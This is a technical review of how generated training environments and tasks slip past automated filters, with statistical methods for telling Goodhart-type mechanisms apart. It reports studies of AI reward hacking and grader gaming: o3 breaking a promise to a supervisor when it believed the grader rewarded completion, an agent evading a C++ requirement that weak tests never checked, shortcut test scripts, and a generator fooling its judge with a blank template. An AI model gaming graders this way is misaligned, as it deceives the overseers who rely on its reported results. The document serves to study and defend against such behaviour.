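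Everything so far is consistent with generators that respond to verdicts without representing the filter. The evidence for strategic behaviour comes from models that adapt to the graders of the coding and other tasks they train on. It applies to environment generators only by analogy, although the same models could be used to generate environments.

Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believes about its grader without changing its past training. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other's stated the reverse. The documents described only each party's preferences, not how models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

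They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from partway through its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model could complete a coding task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A copy of a late version that had learned that the grader rewards completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for a copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both copies of each version had the same habits from earlier training, so habit alone can't explain the difference between them. Beliefs about the grader affected what the model did, and the effect was stronger late in training.

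Reasoning about a grader does not always lead to exploiting it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya's OpenAI post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines the same stretch of o3's training. The model increasingly reasoned about how its tasks were scored or monitored, even in tests where the total length of its reasoning hardly changed. It also searched more often for an assumed grader. Yet successful reward hacking in the training environments remained very rare.

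Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 looks for the same kind of awareness in a model's internal activity. The researchers used a tool that translates this activity into text, and checked the results with a separate method because its output is sometimes fabricated. In coding environments where a model does the grading, they found signs that the model being trained expected a grader, usually without mentioning one in its visible text. This expectation was mostly passive, but sometimes the model seemed to be choosing actions to satisfy the grader. Both became more common during training.

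Anthropic then suppressed the model's internal representations of being graded. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions, and its reward fell. So the representations influenced what it wrote, though mainly how it presented its work, not the solutions. Anthropic made these measurements on a version of the model that differed from the released one, and saw no sign of serious harm to its alignment. Editing the training prompts to look more like ordinary use also reduced these habits, but the signs of grader awareness declined only modestly, so other features of the prompts must matter too.

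People disagree about how much of a model's everyday behaviour this explains. The forum post *models may behave differently in graded episodes* separates "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit", a distinction close to the one between responsive and strategic generators. The post argues that many annoying habits of current models are reflexes, because they persist after the user has made clear that they are unwelcome, whereas a model pursuing approval would drop them.

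In the comments, one of the researchers behind the o3 experiment objected that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The post's author agreed that they can, so the remaining disagreement is about how often they do so outside graded tasks. Another commenter suggested that a model can aim directly at the grader's criteria if they are easy to guess, but that if they are complex and the prompts are realistic, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants.

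## How can the three mechanisms be told apart?

If a filter's false-accept rate rises from 10% to 50%, the generator may have learned what the filter accepts, or it may have started writing unfamiliar kinds of task. Selection alone can also look like exploitation, because a filter usually scores the candidates it chose higher than a second, equally good filter would. Researchers designing drug molecules by computer ran into this problem, and two groups interpreted the same experiment differently.

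### A dispute over drug molecules

In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested whether programs that design molecules exploit flaws in the classifier that scores them. They used three small public datasets, each recording whether molecules are active against a particular protein.

| Protein | Molecules | Active molecules |
|---|---|---|
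| EGFR | 842 | 40 |
| JAK2 | 667 | 140 |
| DRD2 | 842 | 59 |

They split each dataset into two halves with equal proportions of active molecules and trained three classifiers of the same design. The *optimisation classifier* learned from one half, and the generators optimised for its score. The other two were control classifiers, which also predicted activity but played no part in selection. The *seed control* learned from the same half as the optimisation classifier, with a different random seed. The *data control* learned from the other half. Each classifier was a collection of decision trees, and its score was the share of trees that classified a molecule as active.

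Three generators searched for high-scoring molecules. The first mutated and recombined existing molecules, and the second moved a swarm of search points through a space of possible molecules. The third was a neural network retrained on its own best outputs, which makes it a filter-and-retrain loop.

As the search went on, the optimisation score climbed further above the control scores, which sometimes fell. If the generators had been finding active molecules, all three scores should have risen together. The generated molecules were also more similar to the half of the data used to train the optimisation classifier than to the other half. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting peculiarities of one classifier and its training data. They advised stopping a search once the control scores stop rising.

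Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, pointed out that this conclusion assumes, without testing, that ordinary molecules with high optimisation scores also have high control scores. They tested this assumption without a generator, by training the three classifiers on nine tenths of each dataset and scoring the molecules in the remaining tenth. Few of these molecules had high scores, so they enlarged this test set tenfold with close chemical variants. The variants needed no labels because the test only compares scores.

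The classifiers already disagreed on ordinary molecules, and the average difference between the optimisation score and the data control score grew with the optimisation score, reaching about 0.3 for the highest-scoring molecules. For EGFR, the best ordinary molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with the optimisation classifier but below 0.2 with the data control. A generator that simply found more molecules like these would produce the same gap without exploiting the classifier. For EGFR and DRD2, the top-scoring 5% of ordinary molecules also resembled the optimisation classifier's half of the data more than the other half.

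Regressional Goodhart predicts this. In the earlier example where quality and error vary equally, a second filter with independent errors of the same size would give an average score of 60 to candidates that the first filter scored 70, and 70 to those it scored 90. The gap between the filters therefore grows from 10 points to 20 as the search reaches higher scores, even though the generator has learned nothing about either filter.

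### The tolerance-interval test

Langevin and colleagues then asked whether the original disagreement was large enough to explain the gaps seen during generation. Their test works as follows.

1. Divide the range of optimisation scores into 25 bands, and record the control scores of the ordinary molecules in each band.
2. At each stage of the search, take every generated molecule's optimisation score and draw ten control scores at random from the matching band.
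3. Find the range that contains 95% of the drawn scores. This is the range to expect if the classifiers disagree about generated molecules only as much as they disagree about ordinary ones.
4. Check whether the generated molecules' actual control scores fall below that range.

They did not, so the original disagreement could account for the whole effect.

Next, Langevin and colleagues reran the generators on two tasks where the classifiers agreed from the start. For JAK2, they used 200 trees instead of 100 and required each final branch of a tree to cover at least three molecules, so that no tree could base a rule on a single molecule. For the other task, they used a new protein, ALDH1, sorted its molecules into similar pairs (18 active and 46 inactive), and put one member of each pair in each half of the data. In both tasks, the control scores now stayed close to the optimisation score.

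But the rerun also changed where the searches started, from random molecules in a large database to molecules like those in the classifiers' training data. It therefore removed both the disagreement between classifiers and a source of unfamiliar molecules, so it can't show how much each had contributed.

Langevin and colleagues say that generators may still exploit biases. Their test would probably miss a small effect, since a tenth of the EGFR dataset is about 84 molecules, of which perhaps four are active. It also relies entirely on predicted activity, because nobody synthesised the generated molecules. Their work therefore weakens Renz and colleagues' evidence for exploitation but doesn't show that none took place.

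Some molecules from the rerun were also poor drug candidates, with repeated rings or long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, even though the control scores had kept up with the optimization scores. None of the classifiers tested for such problems, so comparing their scores could not have revealed this criterion gap.

### A protocol for environments

The same reasoning works for generated environments, and running an environment is much cheaper than making a molecule. A full diagnosis has six steps.

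1. Draw a random sample of candidates before filtering, find out which are good through test runs or expert review, and record the filter's verdict on each. This gives *p*, *t* and *f*.
2. From the same sample, calculate the share of good candidates at each filter score.
3. Audit a sample of the accepted set, and compare it with what step 2 predicts for candidates with those scores.
4. Score both samples with a control classifier, and check whether the gap between it and the filter is wider in the accepted set than among reference candidates with the same filter score.
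5. Keep the filter fixed and change the generator, first to a version that has had no contact with the filter and then to the same version trained on its verdicts.
6. At every stage, apply a hidden check, which is a test of the goal that neither the generator nor the filter ever sees.

The audits don't have to be huge. With 100 bad candidates in each of two samples, a rise in the false-accept rate from 10% to 20% is twice its standard error. If 40% of candidates are bad, each sample needs about 250 candidates to include 100 bad ones.

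As an example of steps 2 and 3, suppose a judge accepts tasks that it scores 4 or 5. In the reference sample, 60% of the tasks scored 4 and 90% of those scored 5 are good. If 70% of the accepted set scored 4 and 30% scored 5, about 69% of it should be good. If an audit finds that 68% is good, there is no reason to look for a cause other than selection. If it finds 50%, tasks with the same score are good less often than in the reference sample.

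The change may come from the base rate rather than the filter, as it did for the harder themes earlier. Developers should therefore compare each theme separately or repeat step 1 on the new batch. If the filter outputs only yes or no, they can compare *t* and *f* instead of precision, because precision changes with the base rate.

Simpler monitoring statistics can detect a problem but not diagnose it. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal-reasoning models, tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window. It also defines a regret gap,

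regret gap = rise in proxy reward − α × rise in true reward

where α comes from the first tenth of training, when the two rewards are assumed to move together. Either statistic can change under any of the three mechanisms. The correlation can even fall when the filter is working well, as it did earlier among candidates that passed a strict cut-off.

### The same filter with a different generator

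A false-accept rate can jump immediately with a new generator. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model judge all the others' answers without seeing the correct ones. To compare generators fairly, they measured how often a judge caught wrong answers using only the questions that every generator had got wrong at least once.

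Qwen2.5-72B, used as the judge, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The same pattern appeared with nearly all the judges and in all three subjects. No model was trained on the judge's verdicts. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong ones tended to carry an early mistake through consistently, so their wrong answers looked sound.

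Convincing wrong answers are poor evidence that a generator has adapted to a filter, because a more capable generator produces them too. They were the main symptom in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, where a model trained on its own approval.

A higher false-accept rate doesn't necessarily mean a worse training set. Suppose the weaker generator gets 40% of its candidates right, the stronger one gets 80% right, and the filter accepts 90% of the good candidates from both. If the filter also accepts 32% of the weaker generator's bad candidates and 83% of the stronger one's, the bad share of the training set still falls from 35% to 19% with the stronger generator.

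To detect adaptation, developers need to compare the same generator with and without exposure to the filter. In a retry loop, they can remove the rejection messages and acceptance criteria from the prompt. If training has changed the generator's weights, they can compare it with a copy saved beforehand. A better comparison is a second copy trained for just as long on a reward unrelated to the filter, because any training may shift the kinds of task a generator writes.

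The evaluation of *ActivityDiff*, which generates molecules under a classifier's guidance, is a useful model for such comparisons. It scores samples from the classifier's training data, samples from the generator's training data, molecules generated without guidance and molecules generated with it. The difference between the last two groups is the effect of guidance. For environments, the equivalent groups would be the filter's training examples, the generator's training examples, tasks written without feedback and tasks written with it. Both the filter and the hidden check would have to score all four groups.

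Even training directly on a filter's verdicts doesn't always lead to adaptation. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study in which leaky programming tests inflated the training reward by accepting some wrong solutions, but the rewards for wrong code did not grow over 800 steps. The review recommends measuring both of the filter's error rates on the generator's own outputs at the start and end of training. This would distinguish a constant leak, like the one in that study, from a growing exploit.

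Researchers can also plant a flaw in the filter. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that adds known biases to a judge and tracks whether training exploits them. According to *Checking the Checkers*, models exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps. A pipeline's developers could do the same with copies of their filter and generator, for instance by making the filter copy accept any task that contains a certain phrase. If the phrase becomes more common, the generator can learn from the filter's verdicts. If it doesn't, the generator may have written the phrase too rarely to benefit from it.

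### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

When a new generator raises the false-accept rate, developers also need to know whether the extra errors come from unfamiliar tasks. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a classifier's loss of accuracy into three parts, using the cases that the old and new data share. The example below applies this method to bad candidates, with invented figures.

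| Length of task | Share of old bad candidates | Filter accepted | Share of new bad candidates | Filter accepts now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 5% | 0% | – |
| Medium | 20% | 15% | 50% | 20% |
| Long | 0% | – | 50% | 45% |

The false-accept rate has risen from 7% to 32.5%. Only medium tasks appear in both sets, so they serve as the bridge.

- From 7% to 15%: the short tasks, which the filter judged well, have disappeared.
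- From 15% to 20%: the filter accepts more bad tasks of the same length than before.
- From 20% to 32.5%: half of the bad candidates are now long tasks, which the filter never saw in training.

The 12.5-point rise for long tasks and the 8 points from the loss of short tasks both come from a change in the mix of tasks. The first is an extremal effect, and the second is one in a looser sense. Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between these two parts can be somewhat arbitrary. The 5 points for medium tasks are harder to interpret, because the generator may have learned to write medium tasks that the filter overrates, or the tasks may have changed in a way that length doesn't capture.

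Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so Cai and colleagues train another classifier to tell old cases from new ones. Cases it can't confidently assign to either set count as shared. Their method also works with any other quantity in place of the task's features. With the filter's own score, the middle part of the calculation becomes the comparison in step 3.

### Wrong verdicts and missing criteria

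A filter can accept a bad environment because it misapplied its criteria or because the criteria left something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two causes for models that answer medical and science questions. During training, a judge checked each answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. A panel of stronger models from several families then applied the same rubric, so any disagreement pointed to a wrong verdict. Other judges compared answers without a rubric, which could reveal problems that the rubric missed.

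*Checking the Checkers* reports that with a weak judge of medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel considered wrong rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, the share showed no such trend, yet judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The panel consisted of language models, so it may have shared some of the weaker judge's flaws.

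Reviewers of environments can make the same distinction by checking whether each bad environment that the filter accepted meets the filter's stated criteria. If it doesn't, the filter made a mistake. If it does, a criterion is missing, and reviewers can identify it by working out what makes the environment bad. For the loose test suites in Arctic-SWE, the missing criterion would be that wrong fixes must fail.

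### What each mechanism predicts

The table assumes that only one mechanism is present and that the base rate stays constant. "Reference" means the random sample from step 1.

| Test | Regressional | Extremal | Adversarial | Criterion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of good candidates at a given filter score | Same as reference | Falls when the material changes | Falls after feedback begins | Same as reference, and low even at high scores if the defect is common |
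| Gap between filter and control classifier at a given filter score | Same as reference | Often wider | Wider if the flaw is peculiar to the filter, otherwise little change | No wider if both use the same criteria |
| New generator, no contact with the filter | *f* unchanged | *f* changes at once | *f* unchanged | *f* for this defect stays equal to *t* |
| Same generator, with and without feedback | No difference | No difference | *f* higher with feedback | No difference |
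| Stricter pass mark | Fewer bad candidates, unless some errors are very large or depend on quality | May let through a larger share of bad candidates | May let through a larger share of bad candidates | No effect on this defect |
| Hidden check | Finds bad candidates from the first batch, at a steady rate | Finds more when the material changes | Finds more as feedback continues | Finds them from the first batch, even if the filter applies its criteria perfectly |

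No single row is enough to identify the mechanism. For example, Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under stricter selection and suspected an extremal effect, but very large errors can cause the same fall. The row on feedback comes closest to isolating adaptation, but feedback can also lead a generator to produce unfamiliar material, which makes the effect both adversarial and extremal.

### When the control classifier shares the flaw

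The control classifier is the least reliable of these tests when it agrees with the filter, because both classifiers may be making the same errors. This happened when judges from other model families accepted wrong answers that had been optimised against Qwen. Disagreement beyond the reference level suggests that the accepted set contains errors specific to the filter.

Suppose the filter and the control each accept 90% of good candidates. Each also accepts 90% of bad candidates that look plausible and 10% of other bad candidates. Within each group, their verdicts are independent. The base rate is 60%. At first, one in eight bad candidates looks plausible, but after training on the filter's verdicts, half do.

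| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's false-accept rate | 20% | 50% |
| Bad share of the accepted set | 12.9% | 27.0% |
| Filter's false accepts that the control also accepts | 55% | 82% |
| Accepted set that the control also accepts | 85% | 88% |

The bad share has doubled, yet the control now agrees with the filter slightly more often.

How much a control shares with the filter depends on how developers build it. In the molecule experiments, the seed control was trained on the same examples as the optimisation classifier, so it shared errors caused by that sample. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of Renz and colleagues' paper, notes that the data control's score diverged further. But the data control used the same chemical descriptors and the same type of model, so it could still have missed anything that these left out. For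 language-model judges, changing the model may help less than hoped, since *Checking the Checkers* cites an analysis in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

A stronger judge cannot safely replace a hidden check either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that fooled stronger models, including GPT-4.1. Hidden tests that run the environment, or experts who work through it by hand, are less likely to favor plausible text the way a judge does.

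### Dividing up the bad share

Developers can use audits from each stage to estimate how much each change added to the bad share. Suppose the base rate stays at 60% and the true-accept rate at 90%, while only the false-accept rate changes.

| Stage | False-accept rate | Bad share | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 10% | 6.9% | 6.9 points |
| New generator, before any feedback | 20% | 12.9% | 6.0 points |
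| Same generator, after training on verdicts | 50% | 27.0% | 14.1 points |

The first 6.9 points come from errors that the filter was already making on familiar candidates. These points include any criterion gap, which can be separated out using reviewers' answers to the two questions. The next 6.0 points come from the change of generator. Adaptation cannot have caused them, because this generator had not yet received any verdicts.

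The last 14.1 points are the whole effect of training on the filter's verdicts, and some of that effect may be ordinary drift. Training a copy of the model for just as long on an unrelated reward could separate drift from the effect of the verdicts themselves. If that copy had a false-accept rate of 30%, its bad share would be 18.2%. Drift would then account for 5.3 of the 14.1 points and the filter's verdicts for the other 8.8.

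### When two things change at once

A new generator often comes with harder requests, so the base rate changes too. Suppose *p* falls from 60% to 30% while the false-accept rate rises from 10% to 20%. The bad share goes from 6.9% to 34.1%, but the contribution of each change depends on which one the calculation applies first.

| Order | Added by lower base rate | Added by higher false-accept rate |
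|---|---|---|
| Base rate first | 13.7 points | 13.6 points |
| False-accept rate first | 21.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Average | 17.5 points | 9.8 points |

A higher false-accept rate does more damage when there are more bad candidates to accept, so the damage attributed to each factor depends on which is changed first. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) averages over every possible order, a rule known as the Shapley value. The last row of the table uses this rule.

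Here one can avoid the problem by working with odds. The odds that an accepted candidate is bad are

(1 − *p*)/*p* × *f*/*t*

The lower base rate multiplies these odds by 3.5 and the higher false-accept rate doubles them, regardless of which change is applied first. Together they make the odds seven times as high.

The cause of a change cannot be determined by applying either calculation to the final figures alone. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which two different causal processes produce exactly the same loss of performance, so attributing the loss correctly requires knowing how the data arose. Pipeline developers can investigate this more easily than most, because they can rerun their own system with one change at a time.

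Those reruns may show that two changes interact. Suppose developers also train the old generator on the filter's verdicts, and its false-accept rate rises only from 10% to 15%, perhaps because it rarely writes anything that exploits the filter's flaws. Its bad share would be 10.0%, so training alone adds 3.1 percentage points. The new generator alone adds 6.0 points, and both changes together add 20.1, so 11 of those points appear only when a capable generator trains on the filter's verdicts.

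## Which mechanism accounts for most bad environments in practice?

No published study appears to have classified the false accepts of an environment pipeline by mechanism. The nearest evidence comes from audits, which sort bad environments by what is wrong with them, not by why the filter accepted them. Any answer is therefore an inference, and it differs between kinds of pipeline.

In pipelines that filter once or retry rejected candidates, the audits suggest that bad environments come mainly from defects the filter doesn't test for and from ordinary filter errors when few candidates are good. A low base rate of good candidates is not a Goodhart effect, but it increases the number of bad candidates that the filter wrongly accepts. Adaptation to the filter matters most when the filter's verdict is the generator's reward, though even then it sometimes adds little to the existing problems.

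### Weak tests in terminal tasks

*Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) audited TMax, a public collection of 14,399 generated environments in which an agent works through a command line. The audit was part of a training recipe named RIVER. GPT-5.4 read each task's instructions, container definition and scoring tests, without running anything, and judged whether a competent agent could understand the task and whether the tests actually checked the work.

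Each environment received one of eight verdicts: clean, weak tests, tests that contradict the instructions, missing files or services, leaked answers, ambiguous instructions, trivial task, or other fault. Yao and colleagues ran the same audit on two other collections.

| Collection | Clean | Tests too weak | All other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | 35.8% | 40.4% | 23.8% |
| TermiGen | 10.1% | 51.4% | 38.5% |
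| TerminalTraj | 3.3% | 67.2% | 29.5% |

Weak tests account for 57% to 70% of the defective environments in each collection. One TMax task required a C++ program that finds the fastest route between two data centres, and forbade a separate Python solution. The agent's C++ program kept timing out, so the agent worked out the route in Python. The tests checked only that a C++ executable existed and that the answer file was correct, so the agent got full reward.

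Claude Opus 4.8 then judged 120 of the TMax environments again, 15 from each verdict, without seeing GPT-5.4's labels. It found defects in 94 of the 105 that GPT-5.4 had called defective, but agreed with only 6 of the 15 "clean" labels. The true clean share may therefore be well below 35.8%, though 15 environments are too few to estimate how far below.

The two models agreed much less about what was wrong. They gave the same verdict on 22.5% of the sample, which implies they agreed on only 21 of the 105 environments that GPT-5.4 had called defective. Yao and colleagues point out that one environment can have several defects, so two judges can choose different labels and both be right. Even so, the ranking of the defects is less reliable than their total.

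Weak tests probably result from a criterion gap in most cases, as with the loose test suites in *Arctic-SWE*. But we can't be sure from the label alone, because a filter might have looked for weak tests and missed them, or the generator might have learned that loose tests are easier to get accepted.

The defects seem to affect training. Yao and colleagues kept the clean environments that a GPT-5.4 agent could solve in at least one of two attempts, about 3,500 in all. On average, models with 2 to 27 billion parameters gained 106% more on one benchmark and 30% more on another when trained on these environments than when trained on the full TMax collection. Some of the extra gain may come from removing tasks that were too hard.

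A fairer comparison holds the number of environments constant. An 8-billion-parameter model that started at an average score of 12.5 reached 17.7 with 3,500 random TMax environments and 19.4 with the RIVER recipe. The recipe also penalises repeated commands, which may account for part of the difference.

Generated tasks are not always this bad. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports only 8 invalid tasks in a random sample of 144, mostly because of ambiguity, missing information or functions that the software lacked. In that study, the software already existed and a separate judge scored the attempts, so the generator only had to write the task. A generator that also writes the files and the tests has many more chances to introduce contradictions. When Zhang and colleagues hand-checked 80 of their raw synthetic websites, they found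 1,286 defects, about 16 per site.

### What running the code leaves out

*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generates environments to find out why agents fail. It shows the criterion gap more directly because it applies two filters in sequence and counts what each one rejects. An execution check first confirms that a reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A separate language model then reviews the environment for shortcuts, missing requirements and leaked solutions. Rejected candidates go back to the builder, within a fixed budget.

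Of 1,451 build rounds, 349 failed the execution check. Another 638 passed it but failed the review. A pipeline with only the execution check would have accepted 1,102 candidates, 58% of which the reviewer considered defective. The execution check had not malfunctioned, but neither of its two runs tries a shortcut.

The most common finding, a shortcut that earned the reward without the intended work, appeared in 565 rounds. In 323 rounds the scorer did not evaluate the requested outcome, and in 255 it imposed a requirement missing from the instructions. A round could have several findings. The 58% is probably not the share of distinct environments with defects, because a builder that repeats a fault adds to the count each time. The reviewer may also have rejected some good candidates.

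Experts found a similar gap in generated programming exercises. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had a language model write problems, solutions and unit tests, and kept the solutions that passed. Experts who examined the tests for 300 Python problems judged 21% of the test suites correct and complete, and 53.6% correct but incomplete, so nearly three quarters of the correct suites were incomplete.

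Gureja and colleagues conclude that false accepts come mainly from incomplete tests rather than incorrect ones. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the state of the tests and did not trace each wrong solution to the test that should have caught it. The same model usually wrote both the solutions and the tests. If both share its blind spots, the tests miss the cases that the solutions get wrong, so more bad solutions pass than one would expect from the number of missing tests.

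The generated tests also rejected a lot of good work. Of the solutions that failed them, 49% passed tests written by junior experts. The two sets of tests agreed barely more than they would by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### How much the supply of candidates matters

In *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), coding agents turned short themes into small game-like environments. A language model wrote 75 of the themes unaided, and people reviewed and edited the other 25. The filter was the same for both groups, so comparing them shows what happens when people improve only a pipeline's inputs.

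Every environment then went through three checks. It had to run without crashing and produce valid levels. Finally, a stronger and a weaker language model played it, and the pipeline discarded the environment if the weaker model consistently scored higher, since that suggests the rewards are close to random.

| Themes | Runs | Produces valid levels | Passes the two-model check | Passes everything |
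|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 88.0% | 97.0% | 70.3% | 60.0% |
| Reviewed by people | 96.0% | 95.8% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Each column before the last counts only environments that passed the previous check. According to the paper, human review helped mainly by removing inconsistent rules that came from abstract or redundant themes. The difference in the last column is about twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

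These pass rates don't show how many of the accepted candidates were good. The illustrative filter from the first section (*t* = 90%, *f* = 10%) would pass 60% of candidates if 62.5% were good, and 80% if 87.5% were good. Between these two cases, the bad share of the accepted set would fall from 6.3% to 1.6% with no change to the filter.

*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* evaluates CUAJudge, which decides whether an agent has completed its task on a computer. It reports the judge's precision, recall and overall agreement with the reference labels for four agents. These figures are enough to estimate how often each agent actually succeeded and how often the judge accepted a failure.

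| Agent | Attempts that succeeded | *t* | *f* | Accepted attempts that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 85% | 13% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30% | 86% | 13% | 25% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 19% | 71% | 9% | 34% |
| o3 | 9% | 50% | 7% | 58% |

The bad share among accepted attempts was three times as high for o3 as for Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly because o3 had so few successes. The judge also accepted fewer of the successes o3 did have. But it accepted a smaller share of o3's failures than of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so the lower precision doesn't by itself show that o3 had learned to fool the judge.

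A filter can do very well when the supply is good and the criterion is simple. *VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generates pictures with matching questions and answers to train models that interpret images. A judge model checks whether each picture matches a one-sentence statement of the answer, such as "the sailboat's bow is pointing left". If it doesn't, the pipeline can request a small edit to the picture and check again.

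Zhou and colleagues followed one production run from start to finish and checked all 140 attempts by hand, including the rejected ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Picture correct | 99 | 10 |
| Picture wrong | 1 | 30 |

This gives a base rate of 78%, a true-accept rate of 91%, a false-accept rate of 3% and a bad share of 1%. Because there were only 31 wrong pictures, the false-accept rate could be as high as 17%, which would still give an expected bad share of about 5%. The bad share depends more on how many pictures are correct before filtering. If only one in ten were correct, the same 3% false-accept rate would give a bad share of 24%.

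The filter's task is also unusually easy because a picture only has to match one sentence, so the criterion covers nearly the whole goal. A terminal environment has to satisfy dozens of conditions, and an automated check usually covers only a few of them.

### Shortcuts in SWE-Universe

In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 807,693 software-repair environments from real code changes on GitHub. Their pipeline is one of the best places to look for adaptation because it combines a retry loop with a generator fine-tuned on its accepted outputs.

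Each environment starts from a pull request, a proposed change to a project's code. A language model separates the test changes from the fix. A building agent then installs the project's dependencies and writes a script that must fail on the faulty code and succeed on the repaired code. The agent can switch between the two versions to try the script on both. If a submitted script doesn't meet both conditions, the agent receives the result and writes another, for up to 100 turns.

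A script can pass without running the project by searching the source files for a line that the fix added. An agent trained on such a task could earn the reward by inserting the expected text, even if the program didn't work. Chen and colleagues therefore added a detector, a language model that reads each script and rejects those that inspect text when they should run code. A rejection counts as a failed attempt, and the builder tries again.

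Chen and colleagues compared nine models as builders on 320 pull requests. They report the success rate with and without the scripts that the detector flagged, so we can calculate what share of the scripts that passed the execution check was flagged.

| Builder | Passing scripts | Flagged | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 232 | 9 | 3.9% |
| SWE-Universe's own builder | 264 | 13 | 4.9% |
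| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 229 | 15 | 6.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 272 | 23 | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 274 | 32 | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 178 | 22 | 12.4% |

The project's own builder was fine-tuned on successful runs that the detector had not flagged, and Chen and colleagues credit this with discouraging shortcuts. They may be right, but Gemini 3 Pro had a lower flagged share without this fine-tuning, and the difference between the builder and Claude Opus 4.5 is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

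Less reassuringly, the lower figure could also mean that the builder learned to write shortcuts that the detector misses. Suppose that 12 of every 100 passing scripts are shortcuts and that the detector catches 8 of them. The training set then consists of 88 genuine scripts and 4 undetected shortcuts. A builder that reproduced this set perfectly would never be flagged, but 4.3% of its scripts would be shortcuts, slightly more than the 4% that escaped detection before. The total would have fallen from 12% to 4.3%, so both interpretations can be partly true.

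The builder and the detector run on the same fine-tuned model and may share blind spots, which makes undetected shortcuts a greater concern. The detector may also be better or worse at recognising its own model's shortcuts than Claude's, so the flagged shares of different builders are not strictly comparable. People would have to read a sample of the unflagged scripts to find out what the detector misses.

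Besides text-searching scripts, Chen and colleagues found ambiguous task descriptions, containers that did not match the requirements, and tests that did not fit the task. They built a second model-based judge to measure overall quality, and it agreed with human labels 78.7% of the time. By this measure, the collection is about as good as SWE-rebench, an earlier and much smaller one. But with that error rate, the judge can only roughly measure the share of bad tasks. If three quarters of the human-labelled tasks were good, a judge that accepted everything would already score 75%.

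### Generators rewarded by the filter

In self-play training, one model writes tasks and another tries to solve them, and both learn from the outcome. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward for the task writer. When the solver succeeds on some but not all attempts at a task, the reward is one minus the solver's success rate. Some systems multiply this by a judge's score for the task. The measured success rate and the judge together act as the filter.

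This reward can score a faulty task above a well-made one. A well-made task that the solver completes in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, but a task with a faulty scoring rule that accepts one of eight attempts by luck earns 0.875. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) mentions a related system, Self-Guided Self-Play, whose developers found that the task-writing model was hacking its reward. They added a third model to score whether the problems were relevant.

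The clearest case of adaptation is in *Debate as Reward* (2026), where a judge scored a generator's scientific ideas by comparing each one with the abstract of a real paper. The generator learned to submit a template with phrases such as "your answer here" in place of an idea. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for about six epochs (passes through the training data) and was close to 1 by epoch 11. The researchers noticed the problem when they read some of the top-scoring outputs, and they changed the judge. Nearly all of the bad outputs accepted at the end must have come from adaptation, because the judge had accepted almost nothing at the start.

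SWE-World shows that this outcome depends on the quality of the filter. In its learned simulator, the generator is a coding agent and the filter is a verdict model that replaces the real tests. Sun and colleagues trained one agent against a verdict model that answers without reasoning first. After about 20 steps, the agent began to submit short, invalid fixes that the model marked as correct. In a comparison, verdict models were 58% accurate without reasoning and 71% accurate with it. An agent trained against the reasoning version did not collapse in this way, and its success rate under real tests rose from 52% to 55%.

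The simulator's errors did less damage when it only supplied and selected training examples. Agents fine-tuned on 5,700 runs from the simulator solved 52.2% of real problems, compared with 51.4% for agents fine-tuned on the same number of runs in real containers. This is surprising because, in a separate test, about 22% of the fixes that the best verdict model accepted were wrong. Perhaps a run that ends in a wrong fix still contains many useful steps.

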